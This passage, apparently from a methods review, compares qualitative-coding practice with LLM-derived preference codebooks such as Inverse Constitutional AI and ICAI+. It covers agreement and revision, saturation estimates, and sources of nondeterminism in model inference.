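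*Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research* (2026) went through most of this cycle. Three medical students independently coded a focus group in which other students discussed an AI tool for practising clinical cases. They compared their codes and merged those that overlapped, which left 49, each with a definition, rules for inclusion and exclusion, and quotations. GPT-4o then decided whether each code applied to each of the 48 excerpts. It made the same decision as the students 96% of the time, but the mean kappa was only 0.71, and kappa did not exceed 0.60 for 16 of the 49 codes. In nearly all of the matching decisions, GPT-4o and the students agreed that a code was absent. GPT-4o applied a code 151 times, and the students had applied the same code to the same excerpt in only 94 of those cases.

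Figures for each code show which entries need work, and reading the errors shows what kind of work they need. GPT-4o applied "synthesizing information", a code for piecing together a patient's history and test results, to features that students had only suggested for the tool. An exclusion rule for hypothetical features might prevent this. The team skipped the last step of the cycle, because they tested the codebook on the same transcript they had used to write it. GPT-4o was also much better at applying codes than at discovering them. When it wrote its own codes for the same transcript, it missed 21 of the students' 49.

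### A full entry for "prefers professional language"

One of the constitutions that Clifford and colleagues derived from AlpacaEval begins with a principle favouring "more specific and professional language". This principle combines two separate properties, since a reply can be specific but full of slang. Even "professional" alone could mean formal, courteous, technical or free of emojis.

A full entry has the usual parts of a codebook, which MacQueen, McLellan and colleagues (1998) recommend in *Codebook Development for Team-Based Qualitative Analysis*. It also helps to state the direction and to include a near miss, a case that seems to fit the code but doesn't. An entry for "prefers professional language" might look like this:

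| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Label | Professional language |
| Definition | The person prefers wording that would suit a message to a client they have never met. |
| Direction | Vote for the reply with less slang, fewer jokes and fewer emojis. If these point to different replies, vote N. |
| Use when | The person has asked for text to use at work, and the replies differ in at least one of the three features. |
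| Do not use when | The replies differ only in length, layout or technical detail, or the person has asked for a casual tone. |
| Example | The person wants an email to a supplier. Reply A opens with "Dear Ms Okafor" and reply B with "Hiya". Vote A. |
| Near miss | Reply A calls a payment "late" and reply B calls it "in arrears". B is more technical, but neither is casual. Vote N. |

(Terms for borderline cases vary. The tutoring codebook in He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, uses "near misses" for borderline cases that do qualify, so a codebook should define the term.)

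Two models are much more likely to agree on votes with this entry than with the original three words. But each condition is also a claim about the person. If all the evidence came from work emails, "text to use at work" correctly limits the entry to what the evidence covers, but it doesn't imply that the person likes slang in other settings. If the evidence also included personal messages in which the person chose the more formal reply, the condition would be a mistake, even if it improved agreement.

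### Finding out why coders disagree

Low agreement doesn't always mean that the entry is at fault. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, describe a procedure for finding the cause. For each common error, a researcher reads five to ten of the affected documents alongside the codebook and chooses between four explanations:

- The rule is clear and the model misapplied it.
- The human label is wrong, or people labelled similar documents differently.
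- The entry is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, and the existing definition of the concept is enough to repair it.
- Settling the case would require a new criterion that the existing definition doesn't supply.

The researcher rewrites an entry only for the third reason, and only if the same fault appears in most of the documents.

Tai and Li tried this on a codebook that sorts news reports about political violence in Pakistan into 12 types. The model, Llama 3.3, often labelled reports as assassinations when the human label was "other". The codebook's entry for assassination covered any body found with bullet wounds. Tai and Li added that the report must indicate somebody singled out the victim, and they gave "other" positive criteria in place of a vague instruction to use it when nothing else fitted. On 1,045 held-out reports, the F1 score for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. The score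 for riots also rose, from 0.73 to 0.77, although nobody had edited that entry. The model also did badly on government attacks on civilians, but Tai and Li didn't change that entry because the human labels for it were inconsistent.

The fourth explanation will be common with preferences. If two runs disagree about whether technical terms make a reply more professional, rereading the entry won't help, because the answer depends on what the person likes. *Beyond Preferences* gives an example in which a user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both replies ask what this means. The annotator chose the longer one and explained in writing that the other seemed snarky and dismissive. A model could easily infer a preference for detail from the choice alone.

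He and colleagues tested how much such explanations help. Six models applied an early codebook of 29 tutoring techniques to 6,595 remarks by tutors, and the team picked out the remarks on which the models disagreed most. These disagreements showed where the codebook's boundaries were unclear, but not where experts would draw them. When another model rewrote the codebook from the disagreements alone, accuracy against expert labels barely changed, from 53.4% to 53.1%. Two experts then labelled 120 disputed remarks and explained their reasons, which took each just under three hours. A codebook rewritten from those explanations reached 64.9%.

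The experts' final codebook, which took six months of work, reached only 57.8%. The comparison favors the three-hour method, because the same two experts had produced the test labels and their explanations drew on months of practice. Even so, using disagreement to choose which comparisons to ask about seems like a good idea. For a preference codebook, the expert is the person whose preferences it describes, so a developer could show that person the disputed pairs and ask why they chose as they did.

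### ICAI+, an automated revision cycle

Clifford and colleagues' ICAI+ automates the testing and rewriting for Inverse Constitutional AI. It sets aside up to 100 training comparisons as a calibration subset. A model proposes candidate principles as before, and then votes on the calibration comparisons one at a time, with the following rules (the exact thresholds vary slightly between models):

1. After 20 or 50 comparisons, ICAI+ discards a candidate whose coverage is below 2% or 4%.
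2. Once a candidate has received more than four votes for a reply, ICAI+ discards it if its accuracy is below 55%.
3. If its accuracy is between 55% and 65%, a model reads a few comparisons where the candidate succeeded and a few where it failed, and writes a revised version, which goes back into the pool.
4. The process continues until 50 principles have survived.

Suppose "uses professional language" applies to 60 of the 100 calibration comparisons and matches the person's choice in 36 of them. Its accuracy is 60%, so it qualifies for rewriting. If it fails mostly on party invitations and birthday messages, the new version might be "uses professional language, unless the request is for informal writing". Real revisions are similar. For example, one refined principle is a preference for "concrete feature specifics, except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format".

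A qualitative team revises a code when its coders apply it differently, whereas ICAI+ revises a principle when one model's votes fail to match people's choices. ICAI+ never checks whether a second coder would have voted the same way, so it is unsurprising that refinement hardly changed how often different models voted alike.

Clifford and colleagues compared ICAI+ with ordinary ICAI on three datasets with six models each, which makes 18 configurations. In each, they selected 30 principles and used them to predict held-out choices. The averages are:

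| | ICAI | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between a model executor and majority vote | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Reconstruction accuracy, model executor | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Reconstruction accuracy, majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Coverage of a principle, held-out comparisons | 17% | 50% |
| Accuracy of a principle, training comparisons | 72% | 66% |
| Accuracy of a principle, held-out comparisons | 60% | 62% |

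The model executor's gain of one percentage point is smaller than the uncertainty of about two points in each figure. The improvement for majority vote is more informative, because a model executor can make up for poor principles with its own judgement, while majority vote depends entirely on the principles' votes. Since majority vote nearly caught up, the refined principles probably contain more of the information needed to predict the choices.

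The last two rows show that training accuracy can be misleading. Ordinary ICAI's principles were more accurate on the training data, but their accuracy fell by 12 points on held-out comparisons, compared with 4 for the refined ones. Many of the original principles were too narrow. On AlpacaEval with DeepSeek v3.1, their median coverage was 0.4%, or about two of the 520 training comparisons, and their median accuracy was 100%. Their mean accuracy fell from 88% in training to 59% on held-out comparisons.

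The voting prompt also affects whether a rule's exceptions and exclusions work. An exception for requests that ask for brevity works only if the voting model can see the request. The prompt has no separate field for the request, so the text of each sample would have to include it. The prompt also instructs the model to vote "None" only if a rule truly cannot apply, and otherwise to choose the reply that fits better. This raises coverage by forcing votes on near-ties, which a good exclusion rule would leave out.

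### Why a list of statements is not yet a decision rule

Someone coding an interview can attach several codes to the same passage without having to combine them, but a preference codebook needs an executor to turn the votes into one prediction.

Suppose a constitution contains three statements. "Prefers professional language" has an accuracy of 70% and votes for reply A. "Prefers shorter replies" and "prefers replies with examples" each have an accuracy of 60% and vote for reply B. Majority vote predicts B. A priority rule, which follows the most accurate statement that applies, predicts A. A third option is to weight each vote by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is the best rule if the statements' errors are independent:

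$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the statement's accuracy. The weights are 0.85 for A and 0.81 for B (0.405 from each of its two statements), so the prediction is A. If the two weaker statements had each been right 61% of the time, the prediction would have been B. A language model that reads only the three sentences isn't given these accuracies.

The choice of executor makes a large difference. Even with the refined principles, the model executor and majority vote disagreed on more than a fifth of held-out comparisons. Clifford and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating a constitution together with its executor. Publishing the principles without the executor leaves out part of the method.

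Learning the rule from data may not solve the problem. Clifford and colleagues tried decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of questions about the votes. They prove that a tree needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ endpoints to reproduce a majority vote of an odd number *d* of principles exactly. For 29 principles, that is 16,384 endpoints, while a tree for a priority rule needs only 59. A tree small enough to read will therefore tend to behave like a priority rule, even if counting votes would predict better. This may be why the trees reached only 62.3% with refined principles, compared with 64.6% for majority vote.

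### Starting with better candidates

Other variants of ICAI try to improve the candidate principles before testing them. In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) found that ICAI had produced a principle favouring replies that engage with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. Because ICAI keeps a random principle from each cluster, an odd one like this can represent a whole group of sensible ones. Henneking and Beger asked the model for more general principles and kept the one nearest the centre of each cluster. In a second version, they clustered the comparisons by how the two replies differed in content, style or sentiment. The model then wrote principles from three similar comparisons at once, which makes it harder to base a principle on a detail found in only one of them.

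On pairs in which one reply was rated much higher than the other, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 73.8% with the first version and 76.2% with the second. Better clustering made little difference on ordinary pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, where all three methods scored between 60.5% and 60.8%. A constitution of irrelevant principles, such as a preference for cats over dogs, scored 56.6% on those pairs.

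*Beyond Preferences* replaces k-means with hierarchical clustering, so the researcher sets how similar two principles must be to share a group instead of setting the number of groups. This makes a rare but distinct principle less likely to be put in a group where it doesn't belong. In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) have several simulated personas debate each comparison, which produces competing explanations for the choice. On creative writing tasks, the resulting principles predicted preferences better on average than those of earlier methods. Debate seems a sensible way to avoid settling on the first plausible reason, although the personas cannot know which reason the person had.

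### Revising a codebook too far

Revising statements until agreement rises favours whatever is easy to count, as does selecting them by agreement. "Prefers professional language" might become "prefers replies without emojis", which loses most of the meaning. Vague statements can also produce high agreement. Two runs of a model may vote the same way on "prefers well-written replies" because both apply the same standard of good writing.

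*Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) found that more detailed codebooks raised average agreement between models from 0.580 to 0.621, but sometimes lowered it when the models rated how engaging a short story was. The paper suggests that the original instructions may have produced superficial agreement based on a shared bias. Although this is only a hypothesis, it is a reason not to reject a revision automatically when agreement falls.

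ICAI+ has the same risk, because broad principles pass its coverage filter more easily than narrow ones. One refined principle favours "the most correct and complete essential information, unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". Hardly anyone would want the opposite, and the exception leaves the threshold for excessive detail up to each model.

Revision can also tailor a codebook to the people who revise it. Tai and Li describe a codebook for politicians' claims of credit. Its original team reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43, presumably because the team had developed habits that it never wrote down. *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* calls agreement within the original team internal reliability, and agreement that extends to outsiders external reliability. In *Conduct Under Pressure*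 (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to pushy users, three people's alpha rose from 0.46 to 0.79 after adjudication, but the study notes that the higher figure largely measures how consistent one person's rulings were.

Models have habits of their own. When Tai and Li rewrote an entry to correct the errors of one model, Gemma, its F1 score for that category rose by 0.044 on held-out statements, but Llama's fell by 0.029. Longer entries may also be too much for weak models. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a clearer codebook raised agreement between people from about 0.27 to 0.64, while two small models did worse with it. (The people were reclassifying texts they had already seen, so familiarity may explain part of their improvement.)

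The best protection is to measure reliability on a held-out sample that wasn't used for discovery, revision or selection. *Between the Commits* (2026) did this for two models that classified instructions to an AI programmer. The researchers had looked at 166 instructions while developing the codebook, so they calculated kappa on the other 512 and got 0.808. This shows that the rules work beyond the cases used to develop them. However, the researchers had used disagreements between the same two models to revise the codebook, so the result doesn't show whether a third model would apply the rules in the same way. A developer who will only use one model should test that model, but anyone who claims that the codebook entry is clear in itself should also test a model or person that had no part in the revision.

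Agreement on the held-out sample still needs coverage beside it. Suppose a researcher tests four versions of the same statement:

| Version | Coverage | Alpha for direction | Accuracy for this person | Accuracy for other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prefers professional language" | 85% | 0.50 | 62% | 57% |
| The full entry | 40% | 0.78 | 72% | 54% |
| "Prefers replies without emojis" | 5% | 0.97 | 70% | 60% |
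| "Prefers well-written replies" | 98% | 0.82 | 66% | 66% |

The version about emojis has the highest alpha, but it applies to only 5% of comparisons. The fourth version applies to almost all comparisons and has a respectable alpha, but it predicts other people's choices as well as those of the person it describes. The full entry has lower coverage than the original statement because it no longer requires a vote when the replies are equally formal. The lower coverage is acceptable because the remaining votes are clearer.

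If a researcher sees a low alpha on a held-out sample, rewrites the entry and tests it again on the same comparisons, they have started to fit the codebook to that sample. They then need a new sample to measure the final alpha.

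## Saturation: deciding when enough evidence has been read

A held-out sample shows whether the entries in a codebook work, but not whether any entries are missing. A developer who has derived 20 preference statements from 40 comparisons may wonder whether another 40 comparisons would add anything. Qualitative researchers face the same question with interviews and usually continue until saturation, the point at which further evidence yields few or no new codes.

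### Kinds of saturation

The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced the term in 1967 for researchers who build theories from qualitative data. Such a researcher stops when more data no longer help to develop the theory's categories. Later researchers applied the word more loosely. De Paoli and Mathis (2024), in *Reflections on Inductive Thematic Saturation as a potential metric*, use a classification by Saunders and colleagues (2018), which separates four meanings:

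| Kind | What the researcher asks | Example with preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | Would more evidence develop the explanation? | The account of when the person wants short replies, and why, has stopped changing |
| Inductive thematic | Are new codes still appearing? | New comparisons produce no new statements |
| A priori thematic | Does the evidence illustrate the codes chosen in advance? | Every trait on an auditor's list has several clear comparisons |
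| Data | Does new material repeat the old? | The person keeps making the same kind of choice |

Hennink and colleagues (2017) also distinguish code saturation, which covers only the main codes, from meaning saturation, which includes the finer codes beneath them. Suppose "prefers shorter replies" appears in the first ten comparisons. Later comparisons may show that the person makes an exception for recipes, or doesn't mind length when a reply contains code. These comparisons add no new statements, but they change how the developer understands an existing one. To track meaning saturation, a developer therefore has to count new conditions and exceptions as well as new statements.

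Published estimates of how many interviews are enough tend to be low. A review by Hennink and Kaiser (2022) found that studies reached saturation after 12 or 13 interviews on average. These figures don't carry over to comparisons, because an interview covers many questions and a comparison records one choice. If a preference matters in a share *p* of comparisons, the chance that it matters in at least one of *n* is:

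$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 55% of people share a theme, there is a more than 99% chance that it will come up in at least one of six interviews. But if "prefers metric units" matters in only 2% of comparisons, there is a 30% chance that it won't matter in any of the first 60. This calculation assumes that the comparisons are a random sample of what the person asks about.

### Base size, run length and threshold

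*Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies*, a review of health research, describes a simple early rule by Francis and colleagues for deciding when to stop interviewing. Researchers analyse an initial sample of, say, ten interviews, then stop once three more in a row yield nothing new. One unusual interviewee can prolong such a study. Other researchers reported the share of all their codes that had appeared by a given interview, but that share always reaches 100% by the last interview, even if the next person would have said something new.

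Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, avoid this by comparing new codes with those found in an early part of the data. Their method has three settings. The base size is the number of interviews in that early part, the run length is the number of later interviews examined together, and the new-information threshold is the largest acceptable ratio of new codes in the run to codes in the base.

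Suppose a model reads a person's comparisons in batches of ten and writes ten statements per batch. After merging duplicates, the developer counts the new codes:

| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New codes | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Codes so far | 10 | 15 | 18 | 20 | 21 | 21 |

With a base size of four and a run length of two, the base contains 20 codes and the run adds one. New information is 1/20, or 5%, which meets a 5% threshold but not a 0% threshold. At the 5% threshold, Guest and colleagues would report saturation at 4+2 batches, meaning four batches were enough and two more confirmed it. A developer using the 0% threshold would move the run forward by one batch and check batches 6 and 7, still dividing the number of new codes by 20.

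If the developer had merged "prefers concise replies" with "dislikes padding", the base would have had 19 codes and new information would have been 5.3%, so the person's evidence would not have been saturated. Guest and colleagues point out that coding more finely increases both numbers in the ratio, so the effects offset each other. That is true for large codebooks, but with about 20 codes one merger can reverse the result. The ratio also gives every code the same weight, so a newly found dislike of emojis counts as much as a preference for replies in Spanish.

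The method is easy to use, and researchers still rely on it. In *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives* (2026), an interview study in Australian aged care homes, the number of new codes fell from 22 in the first family carer's interview to zero by the fifth.

To test their method, Guest and colleagues applied it to three sets of interviews that researchers had already coded in full. They drew 10,000 resamples from each set, put the interviews in random order, and recorded where the rule would have stopped. They also checked what share of all the known codes had appeared by then. These are the results for two of the sets, with a base of four and a run of two:

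| Interviews | Threshold | Median stopping point (5th to 95th percentile) | Share of known codes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 with men in the US about seeking health care | 5% | 6 (4–9) | 78% |
| Same | 0% | 11 (5–17) | 87% |
| 60 with women in Kenya and South Africa about HIV risk | 5% | 9 (4–16) | 64% |
| Same | 0% | 12 (6–19) | 69% |

A larger base made almost no difference, but a longer run and the stricter threshold each delayed the stopping point. In the more varied set, stopping after a run with no new codes still typically missed about three in ten of the known codes. Guest and colleagues accept that nobody can know what the next five interviews would have added, and rely on earlier evidence that the most common themes appear first. That is somewhat reassuring for an auditor who wants the main preferences of a crowd, but less helpful for personalisation, where an unusual preference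 may be the most useful thing to learn about someone.

### Estimating the codes nobody has seen

The stopping rule uses only the order in which codes first appeared. The number of times each code appeared contains more information. If most codes have turned up repeatedly, the list is probably near completion, whereas many codes with a single appearance suggest that others are still missing. The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate based on this idea in 1953, crediting Alan Turing:

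$$P(\text{next is new})\approx\frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $f_1$ is the number of codes seen exactly once and $n$ is the total number of statements, including repeats. To see why this works, suppose we remove one statement at random and treat it as the next one to be read. Its code is missing from the remaining statements only if it appeared exactly once, which has probability $f_1/n$.

In the example, six batches of ten statements give $n$ = 60. Suppose that 6 of the 21 codes appeared once and 3 appeared twice. The chance that the next statement is new is then 6/60, or 10%, so another batch of ten should produce about one new code. The evidence passed the 5% threshold, but it probably isn't exhausted. A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a lower estimate for the number of unseen codes:

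$$\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}=\frac{6^2}{2\times 3}=6$$

($f_2$ is the number of codes seen exactly twice.) The full list would then have at least 27 codes, and the developer has 21 of them.

Ecologists use such formulas to estimate how many species they have missed, and Guest and colleagues cite work by Tran and colleagues that applied ecological models to open-ended survey answers. The formulas suit statements from language models less well, because a model may invent a preference, whereas biologists rarely record a species that doesn't exist. A statement that appears once may describe a rare preference, but it may also be a mistake that the model would not repeat, or a paraphrase that the merging step missed. If four of the six single codes were paraphrases of common ones, the estimate would drop from 10% to 2/60, or about 3%. The developer should therefore read the six codes that appear once before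 trusting the estimate.

Neither estimate covers preferences that the comparisons couldn't reveal, however many batches the model reads.

### Averaging over random orders

The 5% in the example also depends on luck, because the same six batches could have arrived in 720 different orders, and the number of new codes in the last two depends on which batches those are. A code that appears in only one batch has a 2/6 chance of being in the final pair, so the six such codes contribute two new codes on average. A code that appears in two batches is new to the final pair only if both of its batches are there, a 1/15 chance, so the three such codes contribute another 0.2 on average. No code that appears in three or more batches can first appear in the final pair.

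On average, the last two batches add 2.2 codes to a base of 18.8, so new information is about 12%, not 5%. The order in the table happened to put most of the single codes early. The developer should shuffle the batches many times and plot the average number of codes after each batch, along with the range across orders.

Real data vary in the same way. De Paoli and Mathis cite Constantinou and colleagues (2017), who found that changing the order of interviews changed the point of saturation. In the resamples by Guest and colleagues, the stopping point for the men's interviews at the 0% threshold ranged from 5 to 17. Some of that range comes from drawing interviews with replacement, since a second copy of an interview can't add a code. Shuffling the interviews without replacement isolates the effect of order.

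Shuffling the batches takes almost no extra work if the model has read each batch separately and the developer has merged the statements once, across all the batches. It is harder if the model compares each new statement with a growing codebook, because the order can then affect which codes exist as well as when they appear, so the developer would have to repeat the merging for each order. The curve in its original order is also useful, because a burst of new codes in a person's recent batches may mean that their preferences have changed, and an average over random orders would hide that burst.

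### A slope ratio for language models

De Paoli and Mathis proposed using saturation to check the model's analysis, separate from its traditional use in deciding how many people to interview. They asked GPT-3.5 for the 15 most relevant themes, or codes, in each interview, without showing it the codes from earlier interviews. They then used a second prompt to have the model compare each new code with the existing codebook. They added the code unless the model judged that the codebook already contained the same idea.

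They expected the number of unique codes to level off. In both of their datasets it rose in a nearly straight line, so they compared the slope of that line with the slope for all codes, including duplicates. Both lines cover the same interviews, and the ratio of the slopes therefore reduces to:

$$\text{slope ratio}=\frac{\text{unique codes}}{\text{total codes}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that almost every code was new, and a ratio near 0 means that the model mostly repeated earlier codes. The ratio was 0.12 (66/534) for 39 interviews with software engineers and 0.39 (53/135) for 10 interviews with people who teach data science. De Paoli and Mathis interpret both as a form of saturation, stronger in the first dataset, and suggest that more uniform interviews give lower ratios.

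If new codes appeared at a steady rate, the engineers' interviews would not have met Guest and colleagues' saturation rule. Each pair of interviews added about three unique codes, which is within a 5% threshold only if the base contains at least 60 codes. All 39 interviews together produced only 66.

A low ratio can also result from reading more. In the six-batch example, the ratio falls from 1.00 after the first batch to 21/60, or 0.35, after the sixth. If each of the next six batches adds one new code, the model is finding new preferences at a constant rate, but the ratio still drops to 27/120, or 0.23. The same tendency appears in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025), in which De Paoli applied GPT-4o to interviews about parenting with traits of borderline personality disorder. The ratio was 52/146 (0.36) for parents and 49/115 (0.43) for practitioners, but 84/273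 (0.31) when he analysed both groups together, even though combining the groups should make the material more varied. A developer would learn more from the slope over the last few batches than from the ratio over the whole dataset.

De Paoli and Mathis explain the straight line by the size of the code space, the set of all codes that a model could validly produce. In a simulation, they drew 15 numbers at a time from a fixed range. When the range was small relative to the number of draws, new numbers soon became scarce. When it was large, they kept appearing at a nearly constant rate. With 66 codes already found and 15 more drawn, they calculate the chance of at least one new code as:

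$$1-\left(\frac{66}{\text{size of the code space}}\right)^{15}$$

This gives 59% for a space of 70 codes and 99% for a space of 90, so a researcher who waits for an interview with no new codes may wait a long time.

However, the simulation gives every code the same probability, which doesn't fit their results. If the model had drawn 534 times from 300 equally likely codes, it would have found about 250 of them, not 66. A better explanation is that a few codes appear in nearly every interview while many others appear rarely. The common codes produce most of the duplicates, which keeps the ratio low, while the rare ones keep the line rising. The same pattern would be common in preference data, where almost everyone wants accurate replies and only a few people care about metric units.

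### When the model causes the curve

The curve of new codes depends on how duplicates are merged as well as on the evidence. If paraphrases count as new codes, the curve may never flatten. De Paoli, in *Further Explorations on the Use of Large Language Models for Thematic Analysis*, had GPT-3.5 code the same 15 interviews twice, changing only the length of the description it wrote for each code. With descriptions of up to 40 words, 93 of 183 codes were unique (a ratio of 0.51). When the descriptions had 15 words, 144 of 211 were unique (0.68). The model wrote more codes when the descriptions were short, and it may also have had too little text to recognise duplicates.

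Leftover duplicate codes are hard to detect. De Paoli and Mathis calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of the 66 unique codes from the engineers' interviews and found that no two codes had a similarity of 1. But only virtually identical texts score 1, so this test would miss duplicates that are worded differently, such as "prefers concise replies" and "dislikes padding".

The opposite error is to merge too readily, which flattens the curve early. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) describes AutoTraceGT, a system that builds codebooks of how AI agents behave. In each round, a model can add, merge or confirm categories. As coding progressed, additions became rarer, mergers and confirmations became more common, and the number of categories levelled off. The paper interprets this as a sign of saturation. It may be, but the curve would look the same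 if the model merged more readily as the codebook grew, since a longer list has more categories that a new pattern could roughly fit. The paper also reports that the codebook became increasingly similar to its final version, but this has to happen by the end because the last codebook is the final version.

A developer can test for excessive merging by planting a preference. After the curve has flattened, they add a batch of invented comparisons in which the person always picks the reply with metric units. If no new code appears, the curve flattened because the system can no longer add codes, so it provides little evidence about the person.

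A model can also saturate because it writes the same stock preferences for everyone. The first batch then yields a few codes and later batches add none, so the curve looks ideal even though the model has learned nothing about the person.

Something similar may have happened in *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), which used material from 99 participants. A standard model produced no new codes after the 15th participant, and a model with added background knowledge saturated between the 10th and 15th. The human coder saturated within 20 to 30 participants for common answers, but needed all 99 transcripts for more scattered topics, such as how realistic a virtual reality simulation seemed. On that topic the human had 11 detailed codes under one heading, while the models had four headings with two codes each. The models may have grouped the material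 efficiently or stopped noticing differences, and we can't tell which from the number of participants they needed.

For preferences, the developer can rerun discovery after randomly deciding whether to swap the chosen and rejected replies in each comparison. This keeps the replies the same but removes any information about the person from the choices. If the curve still flattens at the same point with mostly the same codes, the model has mostly been describing the replies or repeating its own assumptions about what people like.

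### When more statements stop improving predictions

A developer who only needs to predict choices could ignore the number of codes and stop when accuracy stops rising. Clifford and colleagues measured how the accuracy of majority vote changed with the number of principles in a constitution. With the refined principles of ICAI+, accuracy improved only marginally beyond 20 to 30 principles, and they used 30 in their experiments. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy fell when they added more, because weaker principles began to outvote better ones.

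This can happen even if every added principle is better than chance. Suppose one principle is right 70% of the time, and the developer adds two that are each right 52% of the time. If all three always apply and their errors are independent, majority vote is right only 62% of the time. Weighting each vote by the log odds that its principle is right would have kept the accuracy at 70%, because the strong principle would always outweigh the other two. The fall therefore shows a limit of majority vote with these principles, not that the people in the dataset have only 20 or 30 preferences.

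Accuracy is also insensitive to rare preferences. If "prefers metric units" applies to 2% of comparisons and the other principles get only half of those right, adding a perfect metric principle raises overall accuracy by one percentage point. That is smaller than the uncertainty in Clifford and colleagues' averages, so the improvement would be too small to detect, even though a person who prefers metric units would notice a recipe in ounces.

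A plateau also doesn't mean that the selected principles cover different things. When Clifford and colleagues chose principles by their individual scores, they got several near-duplicates about giving specific details or examples. Choosing principles that corrected one another's mistakes produced a more varied list. On held-out comparisons, majority vote did about equally well with both kinds of list (65.9% and 65.8% for ICAI+).

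Their experiment varied the number of principles, whereas saturation normally concerns the amount of evidence. To find out whether more comparisons would help, a developer would have to repeat discovery with, for example, 50, 100, 200 and 400 comparisons, and test each constitution on the same held-out choices. If accuracy levelled off, that would be a good reason to stop collecting data for prediction. An auditor looking for rare but harmful preferences should keep collecting.

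### Braun and Clarke's critique

Braun and Clarke, who reject coder agreement as a standard for reflexive analysis, also argued in a 2021 article that saturation is not always a useful test of a thematic analysis. In their view, researchers create codes by interpreting the material, so it doesn't contain a fixed set of codes that can run out. Another reading with a different question in mind may always produce something new, so deciding to stop means judging whether the analysis is good enough for its purpose.

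Research with language models provides a concrete example of this objection. De Paoli and Mathis's prompt required 15 themes from every interview, so the total grew at a rate they had chosen.
Requesting five themes from the same interviews would probably have left out many of the rare ones and made saturation look stronger.

Defenders of saturation can reply that a measure may be useful without proving that the evidence is complete. Guest and colleagues compare their thresholds to the conventional cut-offs for statistical significance, which are also a matter of choice but let readers see how strict a researcher was. They designed the method for applied studies with fairly narrow questions, and say that its use in research with a different philosophy is untested. De Paoli and Mathis present their ratio as a working hypothesis that needs further testing.

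For preference statements, the reply succeeds if the claim is modest. A developer can justifiably report that, with a particular model, prompt and merging rule, further comparisons of the same kind rarely produced new codes. Claiming to have found all of a person's preferences would require much more evidence than a flat curve.

Tran and colleagues define saturation as the point where getting another unit of evidence takes more effort than the expected gain justifies, without claiming completeness. Having a model read ten more existing comparisons takes very little effort, so there is seldom a reason to stop while new codes are still appearing. Asking a person to make ten more choices uses up their time and patience, so a developer might reasonably stop sooner, or show them only pairs that test codes that have appeared only once.

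## Reproducibility across repeated runs and across models

A saturation curve describes what one model found with one prompt. A second run of the same model on the same comparisons might produce different preference statements, and so might a different model. Researchers have mostly measured how much results vary when models apply preference statements, and there is much less evidence on how much they vary when models discover them.

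### Why the same input can produce different output

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model draws one at random, with more likely tokens drawn more often. The draw uses a pseudo-random number generator, which repeats the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain that a run is exactly repeatable if the seed, the model, the input text and the numerical conditions all stay the same.

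Each token affects the ones after it. If a model has written "The person prefers" and the next token is "shorter", the rest of the sentence will be about length, but if the next token is "plain", it will probably be about style. This makes discovery more likely than application to vary between runs. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of differing from an earlier run. A one-token vote would then change 1% of the time, but a 200-token list of preferences would have an 87% chance of differing somewhere. Many of those differences would affect only the wording.

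Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the output can still vary, because computers round numbers and the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

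Thinking Machines Lab argues that the order of additions changes mainly because of batching, although many people attribute it to the processors in a chip finishing their work at unpredictable times. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together, and the size of this batch affects how the software splits up each sum. A user's result can therefore depend on how busy the server is. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of the same prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

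These rounding differences are tiny, so they change the output only when the two most probable tokens are almost tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out. After one such change, however, the rest of the answer may also differ. In practice, the votes that could change are those on borderline comparisons, such as between two replies of nearly equal length.

Researchers who run a model on their own machines can avoid the batching problem. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of the fix for SGLang, a program for running language models. People who use a model through a company's service usually can't control how it batches their requests. Even when researchers use their own machines, the answers may change with the equipment. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that the type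 and number of chips, and how precisely they store numbers, affect models' answers at temperature zero.

Over longer periods, the model itself may change, because companies often offer a model under a general name and can replace the version behind it without telling users. In the codebook study by Tamme and colleagues, six of the eight recorded model names don't specify a dated version, so someone repeating the study might unknowingly use different models. Ten runs on the same afternoon would not reveal this problem. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) treats it as a separate question and examines whether its own study can be run again ten weeks later.

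| Source of variation | When it matters | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Temperature above zero | Fix the seed, where the service allows it, or use temperature zero |
| Batching | Any temperature | Run the model with software that ignores batch size |
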